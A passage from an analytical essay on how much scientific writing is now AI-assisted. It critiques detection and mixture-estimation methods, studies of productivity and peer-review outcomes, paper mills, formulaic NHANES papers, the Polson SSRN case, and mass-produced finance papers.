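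Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, generated AI text and counted how often words appeared in it and in papers from before ChatGPT. They then worked out what mixture of the two would best match each month's new papers. For example, if a word appears in 10% of human sentences, 30% of AI sentences and 14% of new sentences, about a fifth of the new sentences are AI text. When they tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, their estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

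The weak point of this approach is the generated text, because real authors use other models and instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams applied it to the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 18% and 35%.

### Scores for individual papers

Developers train a detector on examples of human and AI text until it can tell them apart. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used a detector called Pangram to study the journal *Organization Science*. Pangram's maker reports 99.84% accuracy on human text, which means it would wrongly flag about 16 of every 10,000 human-written texts. An independent evaluation cited in the paper found that Pangram had a lower rate of false alarms than that and missed 0.45% to 3.8% of AI text.

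Those tests used texts with a clear author. A paper that a person drafted and a model reworded has no obviously correct score. For a text as short as an abstract, Pangram's score also combines confidence that AI was involved with an estimate of how much, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model wrote half the sentences.

Liang and colleagues note that earlier research raised concerns that detectors are unfair to authors who write in a second language. Gartenberg and colleagues checked for this by scoring abstracts from before ChatGPT, and nearly all got low scores regardless of where the authors worked. Pangram therefore doesn't seem to mistake second-language English for AI text. But if a researcher does all the work, writes it up in Korean and has a model translate it, the paper could still get a high score, which would be accurate because the model produced the English wording.

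Estimates based on word counts have the same limitation. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean papers and 82% of Chinese papers were AI-assisted in 2025, compared with 28% of British papers. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and removing the words it overuses. Some of the gap between countries could therefore come from differences in how well authors remove these words. The gap is not evidence about the quality of the research.

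The two methods agree fairly well on totals. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied both to computer science papers on arXiv from 2023 to 2025. The mixture method gave 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for other papers, while Pangram gave 20.0% and 11.4%. This agreement makes it less likely that either method is badly wrong about large groups of papers, although both could miss text that authors had edited heavily.

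### The latest estimates by field

Estimates for different fields are hard to compare because some give the share of papers that contain any AI text and others give the share of sentences written by AI. If a model had rewritten a fifth of the sentences in every paper, the first measure would be 100% and the second 20%.

| Field | Text examined | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Full papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
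| Biomedicine | Abstracts | December 2025 | 68% of abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Economics | Working papers | Summer 2026 | 25–50% of papers | Goldsmith-Pinkham |
| Computer science | Abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Electrical engineering | Abstracts | September 2024 | 18.0% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |

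The mathematics figure is out of date. It also includes some false positives, since the same method found 2.5% in November 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. Rates also vary within a field. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that 19% or 27% of abstracts from 2025 were AI-assisted, depending on the procedure. It puts the rate at 35% in construction journals and 13% in geotechnical ones.

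Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from biomedical papers in December 2025 and found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. This fits the idea that authors mostly want help with prose, but none of these detection methods can tell whether AI chose the question, wrote the code or ran the analysis.

### Output before and after authors adopt AI

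Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text among prolific authors. In computer science, an estimated 22.9% of sentences in abstracts were AI-modified when the first author had posted at least three first-author preprints in the previous year, compared with 20.0% when the first author had posted fewer. The comparison can't show whether AI makes authors more prolific or whether prolific authors are more likely to use AI.

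In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed the same authors over time. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the two versions, and used the differences to score later abstracts for signs of AI writing.

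Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first preprint with a score above a set threshold onward. They compared how many preprints adopters posted each month, before and after that point, with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. This part of the study covered 168,553 authors and left out the core AI fields, where a boom in research could have looked like an effect of the tools.

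| Change in monthly preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +36.2% | +52.9% | +59.8% |
| Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | +37.7% | +89.3% | +88.9% |
| Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries | +23.7% | +40.0% | +46.2% |

Names and workplaces only roughly indicate an author's first language, but the pattern is consistent with AI saving the most time for people who find it hard to write in English. If so, some of the extra papers may report good work that would otherwise have been published later or not at all.

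Early adopters of AI probably differ from other researchers. They may be more ambitious, better organised or under more pressure to publish. Comparing each author with their own earlier output removes differences that stay constant, but not changes that happen at the same time as adoption. For example, a researcher who has just won a grant and hired assistants will post more papers, and might start using AI in the same month.

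The study's method of dating adoption makes this problem worse, because authors can become adopters only by posting a paper. If the detector had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an abstract, an author who posted two papers would have about a 10% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and one who posted ten would have a 40% chance. Authors are therefore more likely to become adopters in unusually productive years. The detector also can't identify which co-author used AI.

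Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that they have not shown causation. They repeated the analysis with other detection methods and thresholds, and separately examined the reliance on abstracts and the role of co-authors. They found an increase each time, though its size varied. These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of one detector produced the result, but they can't rule out that something else, such as a new grant, led a researcher to publish more.

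Even if the whole effect is real, it is too small to explain all of arXiv's recent growth. Extending the earlier trend gives about 24,700 papers for September 2026. If nobody had used AI before September 2024 and everyone had adopted it since, a 36% boost would raise that to about 33,600, but the actual number was 40,363. The tools of 2026 may well raise output more than those of early 2024 did, and the 36% figure leaves out the boom in AI research.

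### Complex prose and weak papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good prose still indicates a good paper. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Those scores are useful because they also cover rejected papers and don't depend on how quickly a journal works.

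Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Writing sophisticated prose used to take effort and knowledge of the subject, so editors could treat it as a rough sign of both, but a model can now produce it for any paper.

Complexity may also partly reflect how much of the paper the model wrote. If authors with the weakest material leave the most writing to AI, their papers will have the most complex prose and the worst results, even if the prose misleads no one. Under either explanation, heavy AI use goes with weaker papers. Neither implies that AI-assisted papers as a group are worse, because the reversal only describes differences among AI-assisted papers.

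After adopting AI, authors also cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were more recent and slightly less famous. This change looks more like an improvement. It doesn't fit the simple explanation that careless authors let a model list the best-known references, though a longer or more varied reference list doesn't prove that anyone read the works in it.

### Submissions to *Organization Science*

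Gartenberg and colleagues, who all edit *Organization Science*, had access to the journal's 6,957 initial submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and to the editorial decisions on them, which preprint servers don't have. They mainly scored abstracts, after checking 230 full manuscripts and finding that abstracts were a reasonable guide to the full text on average but unreliable for any one paper.

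Submissions have reportedly risen 42% since ChatGPT, based on a comparison of January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025. The earlier period is described as before ChatGPT, but about half of it came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If submissions were already rising in 2023, the increase since the release was more than 42%.

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth to AI, because submissions with little or no AI text fell while those with more of it rose. But the same pattern would appear if the journal grew for other reasons while its usual authors took up AI. If the journal used to receive 100 papers, all written without AI, and now receives 142, 62 of them with AI text, then at least 20 of those 62 replaced papers that people would once have written unaided. The other 42 might exist because of AI, or because the field grew and many of its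 members use AI.

The evidence on quality is stronger. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a score above 30% made up a quarter of submissions but only 11% of invitations to revise. Editors invited a revision for about one in 22 of them, compared with about one in eight of the others. The figure of 3.2% for the most heavily AI-written papers will probably rise a little, because editors had not yet decided on nearly a third of those sent to reviewers. Papers in the 15–30% group did at least as well as those with less AI text, so the problem seems to be heavy use.

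Some of the difference comes from who uses AI. An AI score of 100% rather than zero is associated with a 27-point higher chance of desk rejection after adjusting for readability and date. This falls to 19 points after also adjusting for whether all the authors work outside the main English-speaking countries. Those teams had a 32-point higher chance of desk rejection than other teams, and using AI didn't narrow the gap.

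Gartenberg and colleagues found that the link between AI and rejection was no longer statistically significant when they compared papers by the same author with high and low AI scores. High scores may therefore be more common among authors whose papers editors tend to reject anyway, without AI making those papers any worse. They point out that the extra work for the journal is the same either way. The journal has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and roughly doubled its senior editors to 60.

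Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the rejected papers with scores above 70% had been published in other journals, none of them selective, compared with 0.8% of the rejected papers with scores below 15%. The 1.9% is about eight papers, so it is weak evidence that less selective journals are absorbing AI-written work.

Gartenberg and colleagues also use the Flesch score, but they interpret it in the opposite way from Kusumegi and colleagues. In both studies, AI text has longer words and sentences. Kusumegi and colleagues treat that as a traditional sign of merit, while Gartenberg and colleagues call it a decline in writing quality. At their journal, papers with harder prose were desk-rejected slightly more often.

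### AI text in reviews

More than 30% of recent reviews for *Organization Science* contained some AI text. This figure covers the 79% of reviews that reviewers typed or pasted into the journal's system and excludes those they uploaded as PDFs.

Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI text were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. Such reviews had no detectable effect on whether the editor rejected the paper. Editors may have ignored them or relied on the other reviewers. If so, reviewers who saved time with AI passed some of the work on to the editor.

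### Business schools and the UT Dallas list

If pressure to publish drives the use of AI, submissions should have risen most at universities that apply the most pressure. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas (UTD) began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals. The list now has 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Many schools base promotions or bonuses on such lists.

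Schools rarely publish these policies, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred them. They calculated how much each school's yearly output in UTD journals changed between 1990–2004 and 2005–2020, and called schools with above-median growth "responders". They matched 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published about as much before 2005, then compared how the two groups' monthly submissions to *Organization Science* changed after ChatGPT's release.

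| AI score of abstract | Extra monthly submissions per responder school | Without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| 15–30% | +0.060 | +0.048 |
| 30–70% | +0.032 | +0.024 |
| Above 70% | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| All submissions | +0.101 | +0.067 |

The total equals about 1.2 extra papers per school each year. It comes entirely from papers with some AI text, which fits the claim that AI and incentives work together. Gartenberg and colleagues chose the responders using data from before ChatGPT, so a school's later use of AI can't have affected which group they put it in.

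The main weakness is that the definition of a responder is based on growth in publications, which can have many causes. A school that hired more researchers or became richer after 2005 would qualify even if it paid no bonuses and never consulted the list. Its output could easily have kept growing after 2022 for the same reasons.

The comparison also uses numbers of papers instead of percentages. The schools published similar amounts before 2005, so by 2020 the responders were publishing more almost by definition, and they probably submitted more too. If a typical non-responder went from 0.2 to 0.3 submissions a month and a typical responder from 0.4 to 0.6, both would have grown by 50%. But the responder's increase would be larger by 0.1 submissions a month, which is almost exactly the estimate for all schools. Repeating the analysis in percentages would show how much of the result this explains.

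The estimate also depends heavily on a few schools. Leaving out the four schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, out of 96 in total, cuts it by a third, and the increase in papers with scores above 70% is no longer statistically significant.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that incentives led to a surge in poor papers. About 60% of the extra submissions had scores of 15–30%, the group that did best with editors, and only 14% had scores above 70%. Researchers who responded to the incentives may have used AI to write more papers of roughly the usual standard. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy and ask for more rigorous work. Schools' actual bonus and promotion rules would be a better measure, especially if some schools had changed them shortly before or after ChatGPT appeared.

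### Faster writing or more weak papers

Kusumegi et al. and Gartenberg et al. both link AI use to more papers and find that some kinds of AI-assisted paper do badly in peer review. Neither study shows whether the additional papers are the weak ones. For example, one author might use AI to finish two good papers sooner, while another uses it to submit a weak one.

Tracking each author's accepted papers would help show whether the extra papers written with AI are as good as the earlier ones. Suppose an author used to write ten papers, five of which got into journals of a certain standard, and now writes 14 with AI. If seven get in, the extra papers are about as good as the old ones, but if five still get in, the extra four have only added to editors' work. Kusumegi and colleagues already link preprints to publications, so they could do this once the later papers have had time to appear, although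 they would have to allow for journals becoming stricter as submissions rise.

False references are a more direct sign of carelessness. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, for citations to works that don't exist. They estimate that papers from 2025 alone would contain about 147,000 such citations across the four collections if the trends up to August continued. The false references were spread thinly over many papers, and the share of papers with at least one rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. An author who leaves one in has probably not checked the reference list, but a trivial paper can still have accurate references.

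Journals may accept such a paper too, so a better test would have specialists grade papers the same authors wrote before and after adopting AI. The specialists would give separate marks for whether the work is correct and whether the question was worth answering. They shouldn't know which papers were AI-assisted, so a model would first have to rewrite all the papers in the same style.

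## Forensic studies of paper mills and formula papers

Investigators look for evidence such as advertisements for authorship, images that turn up in unrelated papers, and editors who accept far more bad papers than their colleagues do, because signs of AI in a paper's wording don't show whether the named authors did the work or whether the results are real.

### What a paper mill sells

The Russian company International Publisher sold places in the author lists of papers it advertised on its website. *The Top Retractions of 2022* (2022) describes how Brian Perron, Oliver Hiltz-Perron and Bryan Victor compared the advertised titles with published papers and found nearly 200 matches. One journal retracted 30 of these papers about a year after the three had notified it.

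*Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (Abalkina, 2023) examined 1,009 of the company's offers from 2019 to 2021 and linked at least 434 papers to them. Abalkina valued the author places on offer at $6.5 million in total, or about $6,400 per paper, though the company may not have sold them all. Prices vary a good deal, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2023) mentions a paper that sold for $2,000.

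Even $2,000 is several times the ₹25,000 (roughly $300) that St. Xavier's University pays for a paper in a top-quarter journal. The bonus alone wouldn't cover the price, so buying makes more sense for someone who needs the paper to get promoted. Promotion rules like Tribhuvan University's also make the principal author's place the most valuable.

Some mills write the paper themselves, with invented data or recycled images. Others find a finished manuscript and sell places on its author list. A seller who waits until a journal has accepted the paper can offer nearly certain publication, which is one reason publishers distrust late changes to the author list. Elsevier retracted dozens of papers over fake companies and suspicious authorship changes, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

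A mill can also recruit an editor to improve its odds of publication. In 2024 a joint investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch identified more than 30 editors at reputable journals who appeared to be cooperating with mills. Editors have received bribe offers from China, although Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2024) raises the possibility that some senders were trying to swindle the editors. More recently, an Elsevier journal retracted over 100 papers because of authorship problems and editors' conflicts of interest (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026), although an editor can have such a conflict without a mill being involved.

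Publishers and indexes usually react slowly. Clarivate put the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025, and the publisher stopped taking submissions that July. The journal retracted another 119 papers in October 2026, 17 months after the delisting (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026). By then a mill would have had plenty of time to send its papers elsewhere.

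### Editors, brokers and duplicated images

Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, looked for signs that the people behind such papers were working together. They began with *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. If bad papers reached editors at random, a similar share of each editor's papers should be retracted. But they found 45 editors who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of those it later retracted. A paper handled by one of these editors was therefore about 33 times as likely to be retracted as one handled by anyone else. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

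Some authors sent their papers to the same few editors much more often than chance would predict. This is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't prove that each editor took part knowingly, since a mill might have noticed which editors were careless. The 30.2% may also be too high. Once a publisher finds several bad papers handled by one editor, it has reason to check the rest of that editor's papers, while similar papers handled by others go unexamined.

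Richardson and colleagues mapped more than 2,000 papers that shared images. There is no obvious innocent reason for unconnected teams to publish the same image, although a single laboratory might reuse its own by mistake. The linked papers tended to appear in the same journals at around the same time, as they would if someone had produced them in batches and placed them together.

They also tracked a broker in India, the Academic Research and Development Association, through archived copies of its website. The list of journals in which the broker advertised that it could arrange publication grew from 14 in 2018 to more than 80 in 2024. When a database delisted some of these journals, the broker replaced them with others. Delisting can therefore hurt a journal badly but do little harm to the business that supplied its papers.

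The study is best known for comparing growth rates. Richardson and colleagues estimated how long the yearly number of papers in each group took to double. The annual growth rates in the last column are calculated from these doubling times.

| Papers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 5% |
| Papers with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss possible errors | 3.6 years | 21% |
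| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 59% |

The 15-year doubling time looks a little long. Hanson and colleagues' counts for 2016 to 2022 imply that the literature was doubling about every 11 years, but using that figure instead makes little difference to the comparison.

More seriously, nobody can count fake papers directly. The suspected mill papers come from lists compiled by volunteers, who have grown in number and now have better software. If the volunteers checked 30% more papers every year, a constant amount of fraud would appear to grow by 30% a year. The true growth rate could be well below 59% and still far above that of ordinary papers. Growth of 59% a year also can't last long, because mill papers starting at 1% of the literature would outnumber all other papers in about 11 years.

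Just over a quarter of the suspected papers had been retracted, so a count of retractions would underestimate the mills' output several-fold.

### Formula papers from a health survey

The US government has interviewed and examined thousands of people a year for its National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Anyone can download the results, which cover diet, blood tests, chemical exposures and many diseases. Researchers with no laboratory or patients of their own can pick one measurement and one disease, run a standard regression and report whether the two are associated.

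*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries, based on the NHANES US national health database* (Suchak et al., 2025) reports 341 papers of this kind in PubMed and Scopus from 2014 to 9 October 2024. The count includes only studies that related a single factor to a single health condition.

| Period | Single-factor papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | about 4 a year |
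| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

From 2021 on, 292 of the 316 papers had a first author based in China, compared with two of 25 before that. Chinese hospital doctors often need publications for promotion and have little time for research, so a free dataset and a fixed method would suit them. But Suchak and colleagues couldn't tell from the papers whether doctors had done the analyses themselves or bought them from a mill.

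AI didn't start the surge. The counts imply about 11 papers in 2021, and the number tripled in 2022, though ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. The number then grew about 2.5-fold in 2023 and, if the pace of the first nine months continued, threefold in 2024, so growth was no faster after ChatGPT than before it. AI may have helped sustain the growth, particularly by writing code and English prose for people who struggled with either, but the yearly counts can't show this.

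The usual statistical test has a 5% chance of finding an association where none exists. That is reasonable for one question chosen in advance. But if someone tests 100 measurements against 20 diseases, and none of the 2,000 pairs is truly related, about 100 will still pass the test. An author who writes up one of those pairs and leaves out the other 1,999 has produced a paper with real data, correct arithmetic and a false conclusion. If 2,000 authors instead test one pair each, and only those with a positive result write a paper, journals still receive about 100 false findings, even though no single author has done anything wrong.

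A statistical correction can account for multiple testing by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests rises. Suchak and colleagues applied one to 28 papers that each linked a different factor to depression, and only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant. The other 15 aren't necessarily false, since a correction also discards some real effects. But the 28 papers include only published tests. If researchers had tested many more associations, the correction would need to be stricter, and fewer than 13 might remain significant.

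Some authors also used only certain years or age groups without explaining why. NHANES released its data in ten two-year rounds between 1999 and 2018. An author who can choose any unbroken run of rounds has 55 versions of the dataset to try, which gives a weak association many chances to reach statistical significance.

Even a real association may be of little use. Depression has many causes that affect one another, so a link with one blood measurement could reflect income, illness or diet. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this. These papers nearly fit the critics' worry about correct answers to minor questions, except that some of their answers are probably wrong.

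### Other datasets and a wave of letters

The same method can be used with datasets other than NHANES. Spick, who worked on the NHANES study, and other colleagues (2025) found similar surges in papers based on other open health data, including the UK Biobank, the Global Burden of Disease study and the US database of adverse drug reactions. Some of the growth came from new releases and better access, and greater use of a good dataset may be welcome. The warning sign is many papers with nearly the same title and design.

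Peter Degen found formula papers another way, by following citations. The Verge reported in 2026 that his search began with a paper that was being cited too often. Authors who follow a recipe tend to copy its references as well, so a sudden run of citations to one old paper can lead an investigator to dozens of new formula papers. The method is useful because it doesn't depend on wording, which AI can change in seconds. Formula papers can also distort citation counts, since a frequently copied reference brings its author credit without the author having done anything.

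The malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour noticed a related pattern in letters to editors, the short comments that medical journals publish on recent papers. After receiving a letter that criticised his team's work by misrepresenting one of his earlier papers, he and a colleague examined about 730,000 letters from the past two decades. Between 2023 and 2025, nearly 8,000 people suddenly joined the top 5% of letter writers. They made up about 3% of the authors active in those years but wrote 22% of the letters.

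The number of people in the top 5% means little by itself, because somebody will always be there. The newcomers' rapid rise into that group, often after publishing few letters or none, does need explaining. Language models are a likely explanation, because a letter needs no data and a model can write one from the paper being criticised. Letters also appear in publication lists, where a hurried committee may count them along with research papers. But the study identified a change in output, not its cause, and some newcomers might have been students whose supervisors encouraged them to start with letters.

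Bik (2026), in *36 Preprints Withdrawn*, describes an independent scholar, Edward Mason, who started publishing on research integrity even more abruptly. He apparently had no publications on the subject before 2026. By 2 December his ResearchGate profile listed 143 items from that year, 107 of them uploaded between July and October. SSRN had marked all 36 of his preprints there as withdrawn by 23 November. Many of his manuscripts question the work of people who investigate scientific papers, including Bik, so she isn't a neutral observer. His pace makes AI use an obvious suspicion but doesn't prove it on its own.

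### The Polson papers

The most discussed case of 2026 involved Nicholas Polson, a professor of econometrics and statistics at the University of Chicago's business school, where he has worked since 1991. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the economist Jeremy Horpedahl counted 258 working papers that Polson had posted on SSRN that year by 26 August. According to 李 and 安 (2026), in *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行*, 104 of them dated from August, and more than 100 of the 258 listed Vadim Sokolov of George Mason University as a co-author.

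Many of the papers were 20 or 30 pages long, and some were more than 50. At an average of 30 pages, checking each new paper just once in August would have meant reading 120 pages a day. Co-authors could have shared that work, but it would have left very little time for corrections.

Fung (2026), in *What can one believe?*, suspected that the newer profile belonged to an impostor, because Polson's university page linked to a different SSRN profile with only 16 papers, the latest from 2018. Fung also pointed out that the 262 papers on the newer profile had about 7,000 downloads in total and no citations. The lack of citations was weak evidence, because most of the papers were only weeks or months old. Sokolov later confirmed that the account was genuine.

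*The incredible shrinking SSRN page* (2026) records that on 27 August the list shrank from 259 papers to 99, then 44, then one, before the page disappeared. 김 (2026), in *이게 가능해?*, reports that SSRN said it had removed 257 papers and frozen the account after a surge in uploads. Welborn (2026), in *Publisher Removes 200 papers University of Chicago Statistician Wrote*, gives the total as 253. The difference hardly matters and could come from counting at different times or omitting a few older papers.

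Polson had not replied publicly by 29 September, but Sokolov defended the papers. He denied that he and Polson had simply given a chatbot a prompt and uploaded the result. Many of the papers, he said, grew out of notes, mathematics, code or drafts that had accumulated over years, and AI had made it possible to finish them faster than before. The amount of AI help varied by paper. He accepted that some papers might contain errors but objected to critics who called the whole collection fake.

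This defence deserves some weight, because nobody had evaluated all of the papers and critics drew broad conclusions from very few. Sokolov's best example was an article on a chess scandal that the statistics magazine *Chance* had published after several rounds of review. But Polson had posted what appears to be an earlier version in December 2023, so the article is weak evidence about papers written at a rate of four a day.

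The critics' main example was *Theories of Human Connection*, an 80-page manuscript that ranges from biology to game theory. Sokolov agreed that it repeated a claim about predicting divorce without mentioning serious criticism of the method. A reader also reported that the opening quotations of four chapters don't appear in the books the manuscript cites. If so, nobody had checked the quotations properly.

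Sokolov conceded that the authors had not consistently disclosed AI help and should have done so where it was substantial. *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* allows AI for tasks such as editing, translation and finding literature, but requires it to support the author's intellectual contribution and not replace it. SSRN declined to give Sokolov specific reasons for the removal. It may have judged that the papers broke this rule, or it may have acted only on the volume, so removing them all at once doesn't establish that each paper was bad.

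The usual incentives don't explain the case very well. Polson already had tenure, and SSRN collects no APC. The economist Michael Makowsky suggested "intellectual squatting", which means publishing many half-developed ideas to get credit for being first if one of them turns out to matter. 李 and 安 note that he presented this as speculation. If he is right, abolishing publication counts wouldn't remove the motive, since credit for being first would still be valuable.

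### Fraud, formulas and sheer volume

Calling all of these papers "AI slop" obscures the different problems they have. Someone who buys a place on a mill's paper commits fraud, even if a person wrote every word, because they claim credit for work that they didn't do and that may never have been done. In a typical NHANES paper, the data are real and the named authors may have done the analysis, but they leave some tests unreported and the question has little value. Polson and Sokolov put their own names to their papers, and no one has shown that they bought or sold any. The complaints against them concern checking, disclosure and the demands that 258 papers make on readers.

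These categories can overlap, since a mill can sell formula papers and someone who writes formula papers can use AI to produce hundreds. But the distinction affects what a journal can do. Evidence that a paper was sold justifies retracting it. An editor has much weaker grounds for acting against a formula paper with an honest method, although some journals now have special rules for work on open datasets. Prolific authors may have broken no rule unless the journal or preprint server limits submissions or requires them to disclose AI use.

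### Why estimates of the mills' share differ

Estimates of how many papers come from mills range from about 2% to nearly half, partly because some cover submissions and others cover published papers. A 2022 report by the Committee on Publication Ethics and the publishers' association STM found that 2% to 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal. In 2023, Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies sells screening software, estimated that 1.5–2% of all papers published in 2022, and about 3% of those in biology and medicine, closely resembled known mill products.

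Both could be right. Suppose 14% of a journal's submissions come from mills, and its editors accept a tenth of those and half of the others. About 3% of the papers it publishes will then come from mills. Resubmission also inflates the mills' share of submissions. And mills target journals that have accepted their papers before, so the share at a badly affected journal is a poor estimate of the share elsewhere.

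The method of detection makes an even bigger difference. Sabel and colleagues (2023) flagged biomedical papers using simple signs, mainly whether the author gave a private e-mail address, worked at a hospital and had no co-author abroad. They flagged 28% of papers from 2020 and estimated that biomedicine was producing more than 300,000 suspect papers a year. In a test on known cases, their rule flagged 86% of fakes but also 44% of papers presumed genuine.

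The rule flagged 28% of the literature, so it can't wrongly flag 44% of genuine papers in general. If it did, it would have flagged at least 44% of the literature, even with no fakes in it. The genuine papers in the test must have been unusually likely to trigger the rule. The estimated share of fakes in the literature depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate there, which the test didn't measure. If that rate were 10%, 24% of papers would be fake, and if it were 25%, only 5% would be.

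Private e-mail addresses are a particularly doubtful sign, because some hospitals don't provide their doctors with an account. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once* mentions this criticism. It also reports that one of the retracted papers had 30 citations, at least 19 of them from papers by physicians at Chinese hospitals who gave private addresses. That looks suspicious, but it could also mean that Chinese doctors who work on the same treatment read each other's papers.

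Two studies matched papers to listings from the same mill, International Publisher, but reached different counts. Perron's team matched nearly 200 papers and Abalkina matched at least 434. The counts probably differ because the studies covered different offers and had different standards for a match. Both methods miss any paper whose title changed too much before publication, and any mill that deals with its customers in private.

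AI will make some of these methods less effective. Day's software compares new papers with known mill products, so a mill that uses AI instead of its old templates becomes harder to recognise. The measured share of mill papers could then fall even as the true share rises.

### Whether authors still need a mill

An author who would once have paid $2,000 for a paper can now produce one with a $20 subscription, as Wheeler did with his own ideas. Some authors probably take advantage of this. The letters, the NHANES papers and the Polson case all show named authors publishing far more than used to be normal, without needing a mill. However, the evidence that authors are leaving mills because of AI is circumstantial, and no study has followed a mill's customers to see what they did next.

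AI can do some of a paper mill's work. Hong (2025), in *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, describes more than 20 manuscripts he handled as an editor that were AI rewrites of published studies. They copied the structure, methods and even the figures of the originals, but plagiarism software found an overlap of only 2–5%, compared with 10–15% for a typical genuine manuscript. A university that relies on such a check, as Tribhuvan does, would have found nothing wrong with the text.

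Most of these manuscripts listed a single invented author at a well-known university. This puzzled Hong, since nobody can be promoted for a paper under a false name. He wondered whether someone was trying to discredit journals or testing an AI system on them.

Another possible motive for fake papers is to add citations to someone else's work. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes a network of preprints, some on SSRN, with invented authors that cited a real researcher's work. The researcher denied any involvement, said he suspected an impersonator, and asked for the SSRN papers to be retracted.

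But mills have always sold more than writing. A mill with a cooperative editor can offer acceptance, which AI can't give an ordinary author. Some buyers also don't want to do even the little work that AI leaves them. AI cuts the mills' own costs too, and could eventually let them sell something better than fakes, such as correct proofs. Mills may therefore survive by selling acceptance and authorship, along with cheaper papers.

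Prices could help show whether authors still need mills to write papers. If they don't, the price of a place on a paper without guaranteed acceptance should have fallen sharply since 2023, and by more than the price of a place with a guarantee. Investigators could test this using Abalkina's method of collecting advertisements. They could also check whether recent formula papers share images, editors or unlikely combinations of authors, as mill products often do. If these links became rarer while the number of formula papers kept growing, that would suggest that more authors were working on their own.

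## Experiments in producing papers by machine

It's usually hard to tell from a finished paper how much work went into it. But several teams have produced papers by machine and reported what they did, including some of the costs and failed attempts.

### Finance papers from mined data

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, combined items from company accounts into 31,460 possible predictors of stock returns. Removing duplicates and predictors with too little data left 17,074. They tested whether stocks that scored high on each predictor earned different returns from stocks that scored low, and 96 predictors passed every test. One language model named the predictors, and another wrote three papers about each, with a different economic explanation every time. The data work took about a day of computing, and the writing took minutes.

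The *Journal of Economic Literature* published a later version, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote four papers on each of 95 predictors. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that these 380 papers took roughly 12 hours, or just under two minutes each. That time excludes the human work of choosing the subject and building the statistical tests, but Novy-Marx and Velikov have released their code, so another author could skip much of that work.

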